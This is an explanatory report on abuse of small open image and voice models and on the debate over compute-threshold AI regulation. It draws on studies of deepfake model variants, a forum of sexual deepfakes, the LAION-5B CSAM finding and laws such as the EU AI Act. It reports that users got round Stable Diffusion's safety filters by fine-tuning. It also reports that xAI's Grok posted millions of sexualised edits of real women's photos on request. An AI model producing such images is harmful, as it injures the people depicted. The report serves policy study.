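# Harms from small open image and voice models, and what they show about AI regulation

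## The positions on small open models and AI regulation

Since 2022 anyone with a good home computer has been able to download an AI model that turns a typed description into a photorealistic picture. Comparable models copy a person's voice from a recording. People have used the image models to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). NCII means sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent. CSAM is a legal category that can include AI-generated images. Fraudsters have used cloned voices to pose as people their victims trust.

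These harms have become evidence in a debate about what AI law should cover. Several recent laws put their heaviest duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and identify those models mainly by how much computing was used to train them. Supporters of the deployed-model position object that regulation should follow actual use and harm, and so must cover small, widely used models. Supporters of the frontier position reply that rules for AI developers should focus on the most capable models and that other laws should handle deepfakes. Defenders of open release ask how much harm downloadable models add to what older tools and closed services already made possible.

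### Open weights, diffusion and fine-tuning

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, where users send their requests. An open-weight model comes as a file that anyone can download, run and alter on their own hardware. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the consequences: broader access, easier customisation, local use, no way to withdraw the model after release, and little chance for the developer to see what people do with it.

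Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was one of the first open image generators to spread widely outside research. It is a diffusion model, which means that it generates pictures by removing noise. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, published by the research group behind the model, sets out the training. An encoder first compresses each image, so that a picture 512 pixels square (about 786,000 numbers, counting three colour channels) becomes a grid of about 16,000 numbers. The training program adds random noise to the grid, and a neural network predicts that noise from the noisy grid and the image's caption. Training then adjusts the weights to shrink the error, usually written as

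$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise actually added, $z_t$ the compressed image at noise level $t$, $c$ the caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise step by step, with the user's text in place of the caption, and a decoder expands the result to full size. Because the work happens on the small grid, it is cheap. The model card includes instructions for graphics cards with less than 10 GB of memory, and Kapoor and colleagues note that many prominent image models run on an iPhone or a MacBook.

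Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, for instance to give it a particular drawing style. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to do this with less computing power. It keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed while training two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, then adds their product to $W$, giving $W' = W + BA$. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the thin matrices are 8 numbers wide, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The thin matrices form a small add-on file that other people can download and use with the base model. A model variant is a fine-tuned model or add-on shared for others to use.

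This is why safety filters work so poorly on open models. A company that hosts a model can screen each request before the model runs and each picture before the user receives it, using code on its own servers that the user cannot access. When people run an open model on their own machines, they control the filter too and can run the model without it. Safeguards trained into the weights are harder to remove, though fine-tuning can undo those too (as it sometimes can on closed models whose developers allow fine-tuning). Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion, included filters against sexual imagery. According to Kapoor and colleagues, users easily got round them, and pornography made with offshoots of the model soon spread online, some of it resembling real people who had not consented.

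### How far an image model falls below the legal thresholds

Frontier laws count training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed during training. A rough figure for Stable Diffusion's first version takes one line of multiplication. CompVis report 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which on the 256 chips they used comes to a little over three weeks. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second in the half-precision arithmetic common in AI training. No real run keeps its chips at their peak, so assume 30% utilisation:

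$$150{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \times 0.3 \approx 5 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

Even at an unattainable 100%, the answer would be only about 1.7 × 10²³.

| Legal line | Training compute | Multiple of Stable Diffusion v1 |
|---|---|---|
| EU: indicative line for a general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | about 2 |
| EU: presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 200 |
| California SB 53: frontier model | 10²⁶ FLOP | about 2,000 |

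Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an essay for the Center for Data Innovation, reports that New York's RAISE Act adopted California's language in March 2026 and that Illinois's SB 315 matches it. California's SB 53 also reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The first Stable Diffusion would fall outside these laws and the EU's systemic-risk tier even if the utilisation figure were wrong by any plausible amount.

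It is less clear whether small image models fall below the EU's lower threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission acknowledges that image generators have a narrower range of uses than language models, but includes them because their flexible output can serve many distinct tasks. Stable Diffusion v1 would exceed the threshold only if its training hardware ran at about 60% utilisation or more. Later models in the same family took many times more compute, and some of them probably do exceed it. The criterion is only indicative, and a model below it can still qualify if it is unusually general. A model above it can also fall out of scope. The Commission's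 example is a model trained specifically to turn text into speech with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, which is out of scope if speech is all it can competently do. A dedicated voice-cloning model would presumably be out of scope for the same reason.

Developers whose models cross the lower threshold take on modest duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data and, for foreign developers, a representative in the EU. Developers of genuinely free and open-source models below the systemic-risk tier need only the copyright policy and the data summary. None of these duties requires a developer to check whether a model can produce sexual images of real people. Someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more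 than a third of the original training compute. For Stable Diffusion v1, that would be about 50,000 A100 hours, or nearly six years on a single chip, which is far more than anyone making a harmful variant at home would use.

One part of the EU's AI Act now applies regardless of compute. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that from 2 December 2026 the Act prohibits AI-generated non-consensual intimate content and CSAM. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reprints the provisions. They bind providers whose systems are intended to produce such output. They also bind providers whose systems lack adequate safeguards and make such output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Users break the ban only if they use a system to produce such content. Fines reach €35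 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On a plain reading, the ban covers hosted undressing services. It is less clear whether it covers a general image model released only as weights, because the ban refers to AI systems and the answer may depend on how much modification counts as significant. The ban does not cover cloned voices used in fraud unless the audio is sexual, but a separate duty to mark AI output in machine-readable form applies to synthetic speech.

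### The case for regulating deployed models

David Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online technology. He found CSAM in LAION-5B, the public index of images from which Stable Diffusion's developers drew their training data. Days after publishing that finding, he told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that EU legislation was wrong to focus on a model's parameter count or compute, because neither indicated how much harm the model could do: "It's really about what they can do." Generating explicit images takes little computing, he said, and "people can do training at home". He thought worries about artificial general intelligence had influenced the law, and he wanted more attention to immediate harm.

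Thiel's remarks carry particular weight because he had studied the abuse itself. Asked about legislation, he put transparency about training data first and was wary of strict legal rules on how people distribute or host models. His remarks don't amount to a call for licensing small models, and his premise that harm does not scale with compute is compatible with several different policies.

*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) turns the same premise into a general theory of regulation. Frazier and Reddie compare a fleet of heavy pickup trucks driven at 10 mph by careful adults with a fleet of small Fiats driven at 90 mph by inexperienced teenagers. The trucks are more powerful but the Fiats are more dangerous, which is why traffic law regulates driving. Similarly, they argue, a low-compute system in a sensitive setting may do more damage than a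 high-compute model that never leaves a laboratory. They would have developers disclose where their training data came from and what uses it suits, perhaps under a rating scheme like the one for video games, and would keep compute as one possible trigger for closer scrutiny. The analogy fits deepfakes well, but the remedy fits them less well. A suitability rating helps a hospital avoid a model trained on the wrong patients, but it does nothing to stop a user who chooses a model because it can make deepfakes.

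In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Puri, a researcher at RAND, broke past cases of disinformation, phishing, voice-clone fraud and deepfake abuse into the texts, images and audio clips each required, and measured the computing needed to generate them with open models of under 30 billion parameters. He then used random sampling to vary the assumptions thousands of ways. Most of the estimates fell within the capacity of a single older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple desktop. Ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, had more capacity than the upper estimate for every campaign. Puri concludes that protections built for high-compute models leave serious security holes among models that use less compute.

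Puri measured the computing needed to run models, whereas the thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53 count the computing used to train them. His simulations show that small models could produce the material, but not that offenders used them; he notes that reports of real attacks rarely disclose the model. He also found that ordinary workloads such as predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and training recommendation engines each needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns, so compute limits tight enough to stop the campaigns would stop the legitimate work first. To reach small models, the law would therefore need some trigger other than a lower compute threshold.

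The argument has already helped defeat one bill. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which used a compute threshold to define the models it covered. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Transformer's October 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes Newsom as saying the debate was over whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". California later enacted SB 53, which also includes a compute threshold.

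Holders of the deployed-model position also think legislatures should deal with documented harms first. Deepfakes and voice fraud have already harmed identifiable people, while the mass-casualty harms named in frontier laws have so far only been forecast.

### The case for frontier rules

The frontier position starts by conceding much of this. Transformer acknowledges that compute thresholds are "poorly suited to tackling many urgent problems", and the essay's first example is the spread of non-consensual sexual imagery. Thresholds are meant for what it calls anticipated risks, which arise from capabilities that models do not yet have but may soon acquire, such as the ability to give an amateur real help in building a biological weapon. When the essay appeared in October 2024, its author judged that a chatbot offered such a person little more than a search engine did. The proposal was to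 test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities and restrict only those that had them.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the fullest case for regulating by training compute, which everyone agrees is a crude measure. Training compute tracks capability, at least roughly. It is objective, developers can estimate it before training begins, and regulators can verify it afterwards. Because large runs cost millions of dollars, a threshold also exempts universities and small companies. The article says that compute does not track every risk from AI and recommends it only as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. Transformer adds that other measures, such as the number of users or the harm already done, are known only after deployment, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe.

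Stable Diffusion also provides evidence for testing before release, which matters most for open models. Its developers could improve later versions but could not retrieve the copies already on people's computers. Thiel similarly told Hendrix that a company can patch a hosted model far more easily than one whose weights it has released. Society has been able to learn from the harm done with image models and pass laws afterwards, though the victims suffered terribly. Laws passed after an attack with a weapon that could kill thousands might come too late to be useful, so models have to be tested before release.

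The precedent is awkward for the frontier position, though, because Stable Diffusion was a small model and was just as impossible to recall as a large one would have been. By itself, irreversibility is a reason to check any open model before release, whatever its size. The frontier position therefore also needs an argument about cost. Transformer argues that without a threshold, developers would have to run thousands of expensive evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no danger, and that start-ups would suffer most. This is persuasive for small models in general, but less so for photorealistic image generators, because there are relatively few of them and their capacity for sexual imagery was foreseeable without an elaborate evaluation.

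Maldonado argues for keeping frontier AI laws separate from laws on other harms. Frontier statutes define catastrophic risk as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. She places discrimination, surveillance and the misuse of data under a separate layer of law, which applies to how people use a system "rather than how they build it". Her examples are rules on automated decisions and civil rights in Colorado, Illinois and California. They don't cover deepfakes or fraud, but her reasoning applies to those too, and the EU's new nudification ban is close to what she describes. She fears that extending the frontier category to every harm would turn it into a catch-all.

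Maldonado holds the frontier position but has little faith in compute as a way to define the frontier, and she finds no strong technical basis for the current thresholds. The first model passed 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI expects more than 200 notable models above that figure by 2030. Developers can also derive small models that inherit much of a larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. She proposes that a federal body define the frontier by capability and keep the definition up to date.

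The two positions come closest to disagreeing directly about facts over that last trend. Puri examined more than 5,000 open language models and found that the model size needed for a given middling benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. If the size needed for dangerous abilities falls at anything like that rate, testing frontier models does little more than give people time to prepare. Transformer mentions the question of whether thresholds should fall as abilities reach smaller models, but doesn't pursue it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats the delay before an ability spreads as the benefit, since people can use it to build defences. Image and voice generation allowed hardly any such delay, because capable models were small almost from the start.

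### Marginal risk and the defence of open models

Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, argue that open weights spread decisions about acceptable model behaviour beyond a few companies, support competition and innovation, and let outsiders study how models work. Thiel, for example, could examine Stable Diffusion's training data only because its developers had disclosed where the data came from. He suspected that closed models had similar problems that outsiders could not check.

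Kapoor and colleagues weigh these benefits against the marginal risk, which is the harm that open models add beyond closed models and existing technology. They say a study that claims to show such a risk should complete six steps: identify the threat and who poses it, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defences, give evidence of added risk, assess how easily society could defend against that added risk, and state its uncertainties and assumptions. They then grade one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse, including a 2023 report by Lakatos for NCII, a 2023 report by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff for CSAM, and a 2019 paper by Ovadya and Whittlestone for voice cloning.

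| Step | NCII | CSAM | Voice-clone fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | full | full | full |
| Existing risk | partial | full | partial |
| Existing defences | absent | full | partial |
| Evidence of marginal risk | partial | full | partial |
| Ease of defence | partial | full | partial |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | absent | full | full |

These grades measure how complete an argument each study made, not how serious each harm is. NCII has the worst grade in the table, but when Kapoor and colleagues worked through the six steps for NCII themselves, they concluded that open models pose "considerable marginal risk". Image-editing software and face-swapping tools had long made such pictures possible, and one automated service had produced more than 100,000 of them by 2020. Open models could also be fine-tuned to a specific person, after which somebody with no skill could use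 the result. The CSAM study was the only one of the seven to complete every step, partly because it measured how common generated images were and traced most of them to an open family of models. The voice-cloning paper predates the tools now in circulation, so its middling grade has little bearing on the present.

The framework therefore defends open models less than its use in debate might suggest. Its results in early 2024 were reassuring on automated hacking but unfavourable on sexual images. Its main effect was to shift the remedy from base models to variants tailored for NCII. Kapoor and colleagues think stopping the spread of base models is generally infeasible, since they already run on phones and laptops, but they call a crackdown on the tailored variants "feasible and warranted". They also admit that the framework cannot weigh benefits against risks and does not cover dangers nobody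 has yet imagined, which are a large part of what frontier testing is supposed to catch.

### Three questions of fact

Much of this disagreement is about values, or about how to weigh a documented injury against a forecast disaster. Some of it depends on facts that researchers can check, the most basic being which models produced the harmful images and voices. The case for the deployed-model position depends heavily on the belief that small open models did. If offenders mostly used closed commercial services or older software, the marginal risk of open weights is smaller, though the case for regulating those services is no weaker.

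Different training data or a stronger safeguard might have kept the first open image models from producing abuse material. If so, lawmakers missed an opportunity by requiring nothing of small developers before release. But if hobbyists could have restored any missing ability with an evening of fine-tuning, a duty on the original developer would at most have delayed the harm.

The frontier position also depends on other laws to contain the harms that frontier laws do not cover. These include criminal statutes, removal duties for platforms, bans on undressing services, and fraud rules for banks and telephone companies. Kapoor and colleagues were unsure that such laws could do this, since people share deepfake images through anonymous and encrypted channels. If these laws fail, it will not help victims to know that the thresholds were never meant for deepfakes.

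## Sexual deepfakes of adults and the models that made them

The clearest sign that people use open models to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is the number of model variants built to imitate real people. Researchers can count these variants fairly easily, but establishing which models made the images people posted is much harder, and they have done so in only a few places.

### Variants made to imitate real people

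Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied Civitai, a website where hobbyists share image models. They collected metadata (names, tags, descriptions, upload dates and download counts) but did not run the models, since that could have produced more deepfakes. By the end of 2024, the site had 34,439 model variants meant to depict an identifiable person, which uploaders tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded these variants 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five of the variants were LoRA add-ons. They came from 2,804 accounts, one of which uploaded 975.

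The study's best-known figure, that 96% of deepfake variants target women, comes from a smaller set. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face, a general repository of AI models, for variants named after Stable Diffusion or Flux, an open image model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They dropped the rarely used ones and read the names and descriptions of the other 15,349. Of these, 2,083 were deepfake variants, meant for depicting identifiable people. They made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants.

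These numbers measure the supply of tools. The 15 million downloads can't be converted into a number of images or victims, because one person may download a variant and never use it while another makes thousands of pictures with a single copy. The labels are also an imperfect guide to intent. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". In the hand-labelled set, 257 of the 2,083 deepfake variants (12%) were openly sexual, usually because the person named worked in adult entertainment. But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide what a variant was for. The true share intended for NCII could be far above 12%, but it can't be determined from metadata.

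Hawkins and colleagues also report that making a variant takes as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. They took the number of photographs from uploaders' descriptions and a guide on Civitai, and the time from a video tutorial. Some of the most popular variants used about 200 photographs. The claim is plausible because LoRA trains only a small part of the model, but it describes what hobbyists say is possible, not what is typical.

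### What people posted on one forum

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, examined the images and videos themselves, using posts from 27 January to 8 March 2026 on an anonymous message board where some users request sexual images of particular people and others make them. They used software to pick out the explicit images, then a commercial detector from Hive AI to separate fully generated pictures from photographs. That detector tends to miss real photographs with only the clothing altered, so they trained a second classifier to find these "undress" images. They checked 200 of the videos by hand and found that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content, so they counted all 8,203. The total was 24,105 images and videos.

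Hive's detector also ranks the models most likely to have produced each item. Cui and colleagues assigned each fully generated image to the top-ranked model, and each video to the model chosen by majority vote across five frames.

| Material | Items | Detector's top guess | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully generated images | 13,539 | Stable Diffusion family 42.4%, Flux 15.3% | 42.3% |
| Videos | 8,203 | Wan 66.5%, Hunyuan 7.3% | 26.2% |
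| Partly edited "undress" images | 2,363 | None attempted | 100% |

All four named model families have open weights, and two of them, Wan and Hunyuan, are video models. Together, the four families account for 58% of the fully generated images and 74% of the videos. These total about 13,900 items, or 58% of the whole dataset, including the unattributed images. The written analysis does not name the models behind the remainder, which could come from other open models or closed services, or reflect mistakes by the detector. The study therefore supports the claim that open models made most of the material on this board, but not that they made nearly all of it.

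Even that claim depends on how accurately the detector can name the model that made an image, and Cui and colleagues report no figure for this. The earlier research they cite in the detector's favour tested a different task, telling AI images from real ones. Their other evidence is consistent with the claim. Among 4,216 fine-tuned models that users of the board shared through working links, the most common bases were SDXL (36%), a later member of the Stable Diffusion family, and Flux (29.5%).

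In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched Civitai for content made with ten popular open video models. Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos they could match to a model, but also for 91% of the non-sexual ones, so much of its dominance in sexual content reflects its general popularity. Because the comparison included only open models, it cannot show how much closed models contributed.

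The choice of forum matters more than any of these technical doubts. Someone who can get the image from an app has little reason to ask strangers for it, so a board like this attracts requests to people who run their own models. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe images from commercial nudification services or private groups. Their percentages describe the board and don't measure open models' share of all sexual deepfakes.

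Non-celebrities appeared in 55.8% of the items, against 4.7% in earlier research. The researchers interpret this as a move from public figures towards people users know. Some of the shift is probably real, but much of the earlier work looked at a marketplace that allowed only celebrities, so the comparison reflects differences between sites as well as change over time. Of the 16,876 requests, which are better evidence of what users want, 12,615 (75%) were for non-celebrities. Some of the people making the images demanded to know the woman's name and her relationship to the requester.

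The techniques seem to have changed along with the targets. The detector ranked SDXL as the most likely source for 36% of celebrity images but only 18% of non-celebrity images. Cui and colleagues attribute the gap to add-ons trained on a particular celebrity, which require multiple photographs. Newer tools can work from one picture, so they can be used against anyone with a photo on social media.

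Yet even with free models, most requesters on the board still depended on somebody else's skill and hardware. Only 23% of requests received a matching image, although the true rate is probably higher because the face-matching software misses some matches. Sixty-one regular producers who posted under a name made a fifth of all the material.

### Grok and the 3 million images

Grok, the chatbot of xAI, removed that dependence. xAI is the frontier AI company that owns the social network X, and Grok's image model is closed. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's account on X to undress women in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 4.4 million images of all kinds from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, up from about 312,000 in the preceding nine days.

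The estimate of 3 million sexualised images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days and used AI to help classify them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of them, or 65%, met the definition of sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712 of the full set. Random sampling error is only about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 images.

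The definition adds far more uncertainty. It covered sexual positions, revealing clothing (including swimwear), and fluids meant to look sexual. The Center did not examine the users' prompts or the original photographs. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images in just 11 days* explains that the Center therefore could not tell which images were edits of real photographs, which originals were already sexualised, or whether the people shown had consented. An unknown share of the sexualised pictures in the figure were NCII.

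Two other counts support the general scale. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of Grok's images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of a separate set of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire. Women made up 81% of those people, so about 43% of the set showed women in minimal attire.

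A bikini edit is not the same as the explicit material on the message board, so the totals are not directly comparable. But even if only one in a hundred of the 3 million images was as serious as a typical item on the board, Grok would have produced 30,000 such images in 11 days, more than Cui and colleagues found in 41 days. Neither count includes what people made in private, which rules out any estimate of the overall split between open and closed models.

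Supporters of the deployed-model position can point to Grok as a case where the harm came from how a company used a model and had little to do with its training compute. Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* traces the images to design decisions at xAI, which supplied both the generator and the platform where they were published. Frontier statutes offered little help to the women affected. The case is weaker evidence that lawmakers have neglected small models in particular, since the model belonged to a large and already prominent company.

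Supporters of the frontier position can point to how quickly authorities used other laws. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. Two weeks later the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act (BISI, *Deepfake Regulation Accelerates After Grok Controversy*), and on 3 February French authorities searched X's Paris offices (Branch 2026, *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*). Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that much effective AI regulation may come from applying existing laws against specific harms. It also argues that removing posts afterwards is inadequate and that regulators should control what models can do, which is closer to the deployed-model position.

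Grok, a closed product, produced sexual deepfakes on a huge scale, so defenders of open weights can argue that the marginal risk of open weights is smaller than critics assume. This argument is only partly convincing, because closed weights gave both xAI and OpenAI the means to prevent abuse, and xAI made much less use of those means. OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a closed image model with filters on prompts and outputs, four months before Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone managed to use DALL-E 2 for NCII of particular people at scale.

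X could also add restrictions after the harm had begun. On 8 January it limited image requests to paying users, which sharply cut the number of images, and it later said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private. The developer of an open model could not have imposed even these partial limits.

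### The unknown models behind paid nudification sites

Nudification sites and apps form a commercial market between the message board and Grok. They let a customer upload a photograph of a clothed person and buy a fake nude, sometimes for as little as six cents. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gathers evidence of the market's size from journalists and watchdog groups. One estimate, informed by an audit of 85 websites, puts the whole trade at more than $36 million. A much earlier count of 34 providers found over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023.

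Nobody has established which models these businesses run. Ding and colleagues note that the sites advertise generative AI without naming the model, and they know of no study linking the sites to particular models. Kamachee and colleagues place undressing apps downstream of open-weight variants in their supply-chain diagram. This is a reasonable inference, because an operator could run an open model without a developer's filters or the risk of losing access. But undressing apps already had large audiences in the 2010s, before Stable Diffusion existed.

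Not knowing which models nudification sites use matters a good deal for the marginal-risk debate. If most of the sites run on open weights, open models are used for a large volume of abuse that the forum study could not capture. It matters less for regulating the sites, which are businesses selling a recognisable service whatever software they use. The same audit found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of the 85 websites, and that 53 let users sign in with Google. A regulator could put pressure on those suppliers without knowing anything about the model.

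### What happened when hosts removed variants

In 2025 Civitai, the site where Hawkins and colleagues had found nearly all the deepfake variants, banned models that depict real people. Kapoor and colleagues had called this kind of crackdown on tailored variants feasible. Users responded by saving copies of the models. According to Ding and colleagues, journalists at 404 Media later found that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

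Cui and colleagues found that users of the message board shared 1,451 fine-tuned models with descriptions advertising sexual content, and that 98.7% of the links to those models led to a single public archive. Nearly all the models shared from the archive had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face. In 63% of cases, the original host had deleted the model at least once, but anyone could still download it.

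The 63% figure shows that many variants survive deletion, but it does not give the chance that any particular one will. The researchers collected only working links, and the archive exists to preserve models that other sites remove, so a deleted variant that had vanished altogether could not appear in their data. No one has measured whether total downloads fell after Civitai's ban. They may well have, since a curious beginner is more likely to find a popular website than an obscure archive. Kamachee and colleagues argue that this kind of friction reduces harm even when determined users can get around it.

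A ban on likenesses would also not prevent the abuse that most requesters on the board were seeking, because someone can undress a classmate from one photograph without a model of her. Of the 1,451 sexual models, 864 imitated a specific person, overwhelmingly female celebrities. The other 587 were for general sexual scenes or types of people, so the ban would not cover them.

### How far laws on use and hosting reach

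The main American federal law on the subject is the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. It prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or computer-generated. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. The forum study and the counts of Grok's images use data from before the requirement took effect, so they offer no evidence on whether platforms comply or how vigorously the Commission has acted.

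The Act's design suggests two likely weaknesses. First, it depends on someone making a report, and Cui and colleagues found that images of non-celebrities rarely left the thread where they first appeared. A woman who never learns that an image exists cannot ask a platform to remove it. Second, the Act covers only distribution, so it places no obligations on the people who build image models, the sites that host model variants, or a user who makes an image and keeps it.

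Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws that cover sexual deepfakes, from 44 states, and found that most target the individuals who make, solicit or share the images. Only five explicitly address technology companies, and some of those apply only to platforms. Minnesota added another in May 2026, which forbids the owners of websites and apps to let users nudify a photograph. The researchers interpret it as not covering the underlying models.

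Laws on use and hosting have worked best against companies that a regulator can identify and that have something to lose. The largest dedicated deepfake site, which had 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. X restricted Grok within about two weeks of the surge. But the Online Safety Act already required X to assess such risks and take proportionate steps to prevent illegal images, and X neglected these duties, according to a University of Oxford (2026) commentary. Grok had posted millions of pictures by the time Ofcom opened its investigation. These laws give regulators even less leverage over an anonymous board whose regulars run models at home.

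This is a serious problem for the claim that such laws are enough, but duties on small developers would not necessarily have done better. Wan's developers say they filtered inappropriate material out of its training data, and users fine-tuned it to produce sexual videos anyway. Arkansas is already trying a version of developer liability with no compute threshold. Its attorney general may sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make a deepfake, if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". A court would have to decide whether a safeguard is reasonable if users can remove it on their own computers.

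## Child abuse images, the LAION-5B finding and what developers could have prevented

It is easier to judge whether a developer's safeguards would have made a difference for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) than for deepfakes of adults. Researchers have inspected the training data for one of the models offenders used most and can compare that model with a later version trained on filtered data.

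The model is Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway released in October 2022. It was the most popular base model among offenders, according to *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a case study by Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds tools against child sexual abuse. Offenders mostly used variants that hobbyists had trained further on adult pornography, and some fine-tuned those variants on real abuse images. In the offender communities that Thorn sampled, photorealistic AI images made up about 1% of the abuse files shared. That share held steady after June 2023, but the proportion of AI images that looked photorealistic rose from 66% to 82.8%. Thorn gives no breakdown by model, and its evidence is from 2024 or earlier. Offenders may since have moved to newer models, as many makers of adult deepfakes have.

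### How Thiel searched the training data

LAION-5B, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, is an index of 5.85 billion entries that LAION, a German nonprofit, compiled from a public archive of web pages. Each entry gives an image's web address, caption and dimensions, along with a few automated estimates, including the probability that the image is sexual or otherwise unsafe. The index contains no pictures, so anyone who wants to train a model on it has to download them from the original websites. The developers of Stable Diffusion did this for parts of the index, mainly the English-language part.

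American law forbids most researchers to look at CSAM, even to confirm what it is, so David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory relied largely on hash matching. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for images their analysts have identified as abuse, so a company can recognise a copy without its staff viewing it. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, summarises the visual pattern instead. Two images match if their perceptual hashes are close enough, so the method still works after an image is resized or compressed. Neither kind can recognise an image that isn't on the list.

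Thiel began in about September 2023, after an outside researcher had reported a suspicious entry and could not get anyone to act. He told Hendrix that the PhotoDNA service accepted about five requests a second by default, and at that rate checking all 5.85 billion entries would have taken 37 years. He therefore started with entries that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe. He submitted only their web addresses, so the service fetched and checked the pictures and his computers never held them. Matches went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff can lawfully view such material. They removed false positives and marked images where the person's age was unclear.

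The confirmed matches then became starting points for a nearest-neighbour search. A neural network can represent a picture's content as a list of numbers, with similar content producing similar numbers, and the search finds the entries whose numbers are closest to those of a given image. In one segment of the index, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 matches led to 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognised 88 of these, or about 4.5%. They were copies of 43 different images, some of which appeared as many as eight times.

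Thiel looked for abuse images that were not yet on any list by using a classifier, built by Thorn, that estimates whether a picture is CSAM. He sent the highest-scoring results to the Canadian Centre. He also compared exact hashes stored in the dataset's metadata with a list from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of such material. This does not require downloading the images, so it can identify those that have since gone offline.

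### One entry in 1.8 million

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, published the results that December. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), he found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The rate of suspected entries is

$$\frac{3{,}226}{5.85 \times 10^9} \approx \frac{1}{1.8 \text{ million}}$$

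For validated entries alone, it is about one in 5.8 million.

Both figures are probably too low. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead, and correcting for that alone would raise the suspected total to about 4,600. He also expected abuse images to disappear faster than other pictures, and he knew the hash lists were incomplete. His "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found, or roughly 6,500 to 16,000.

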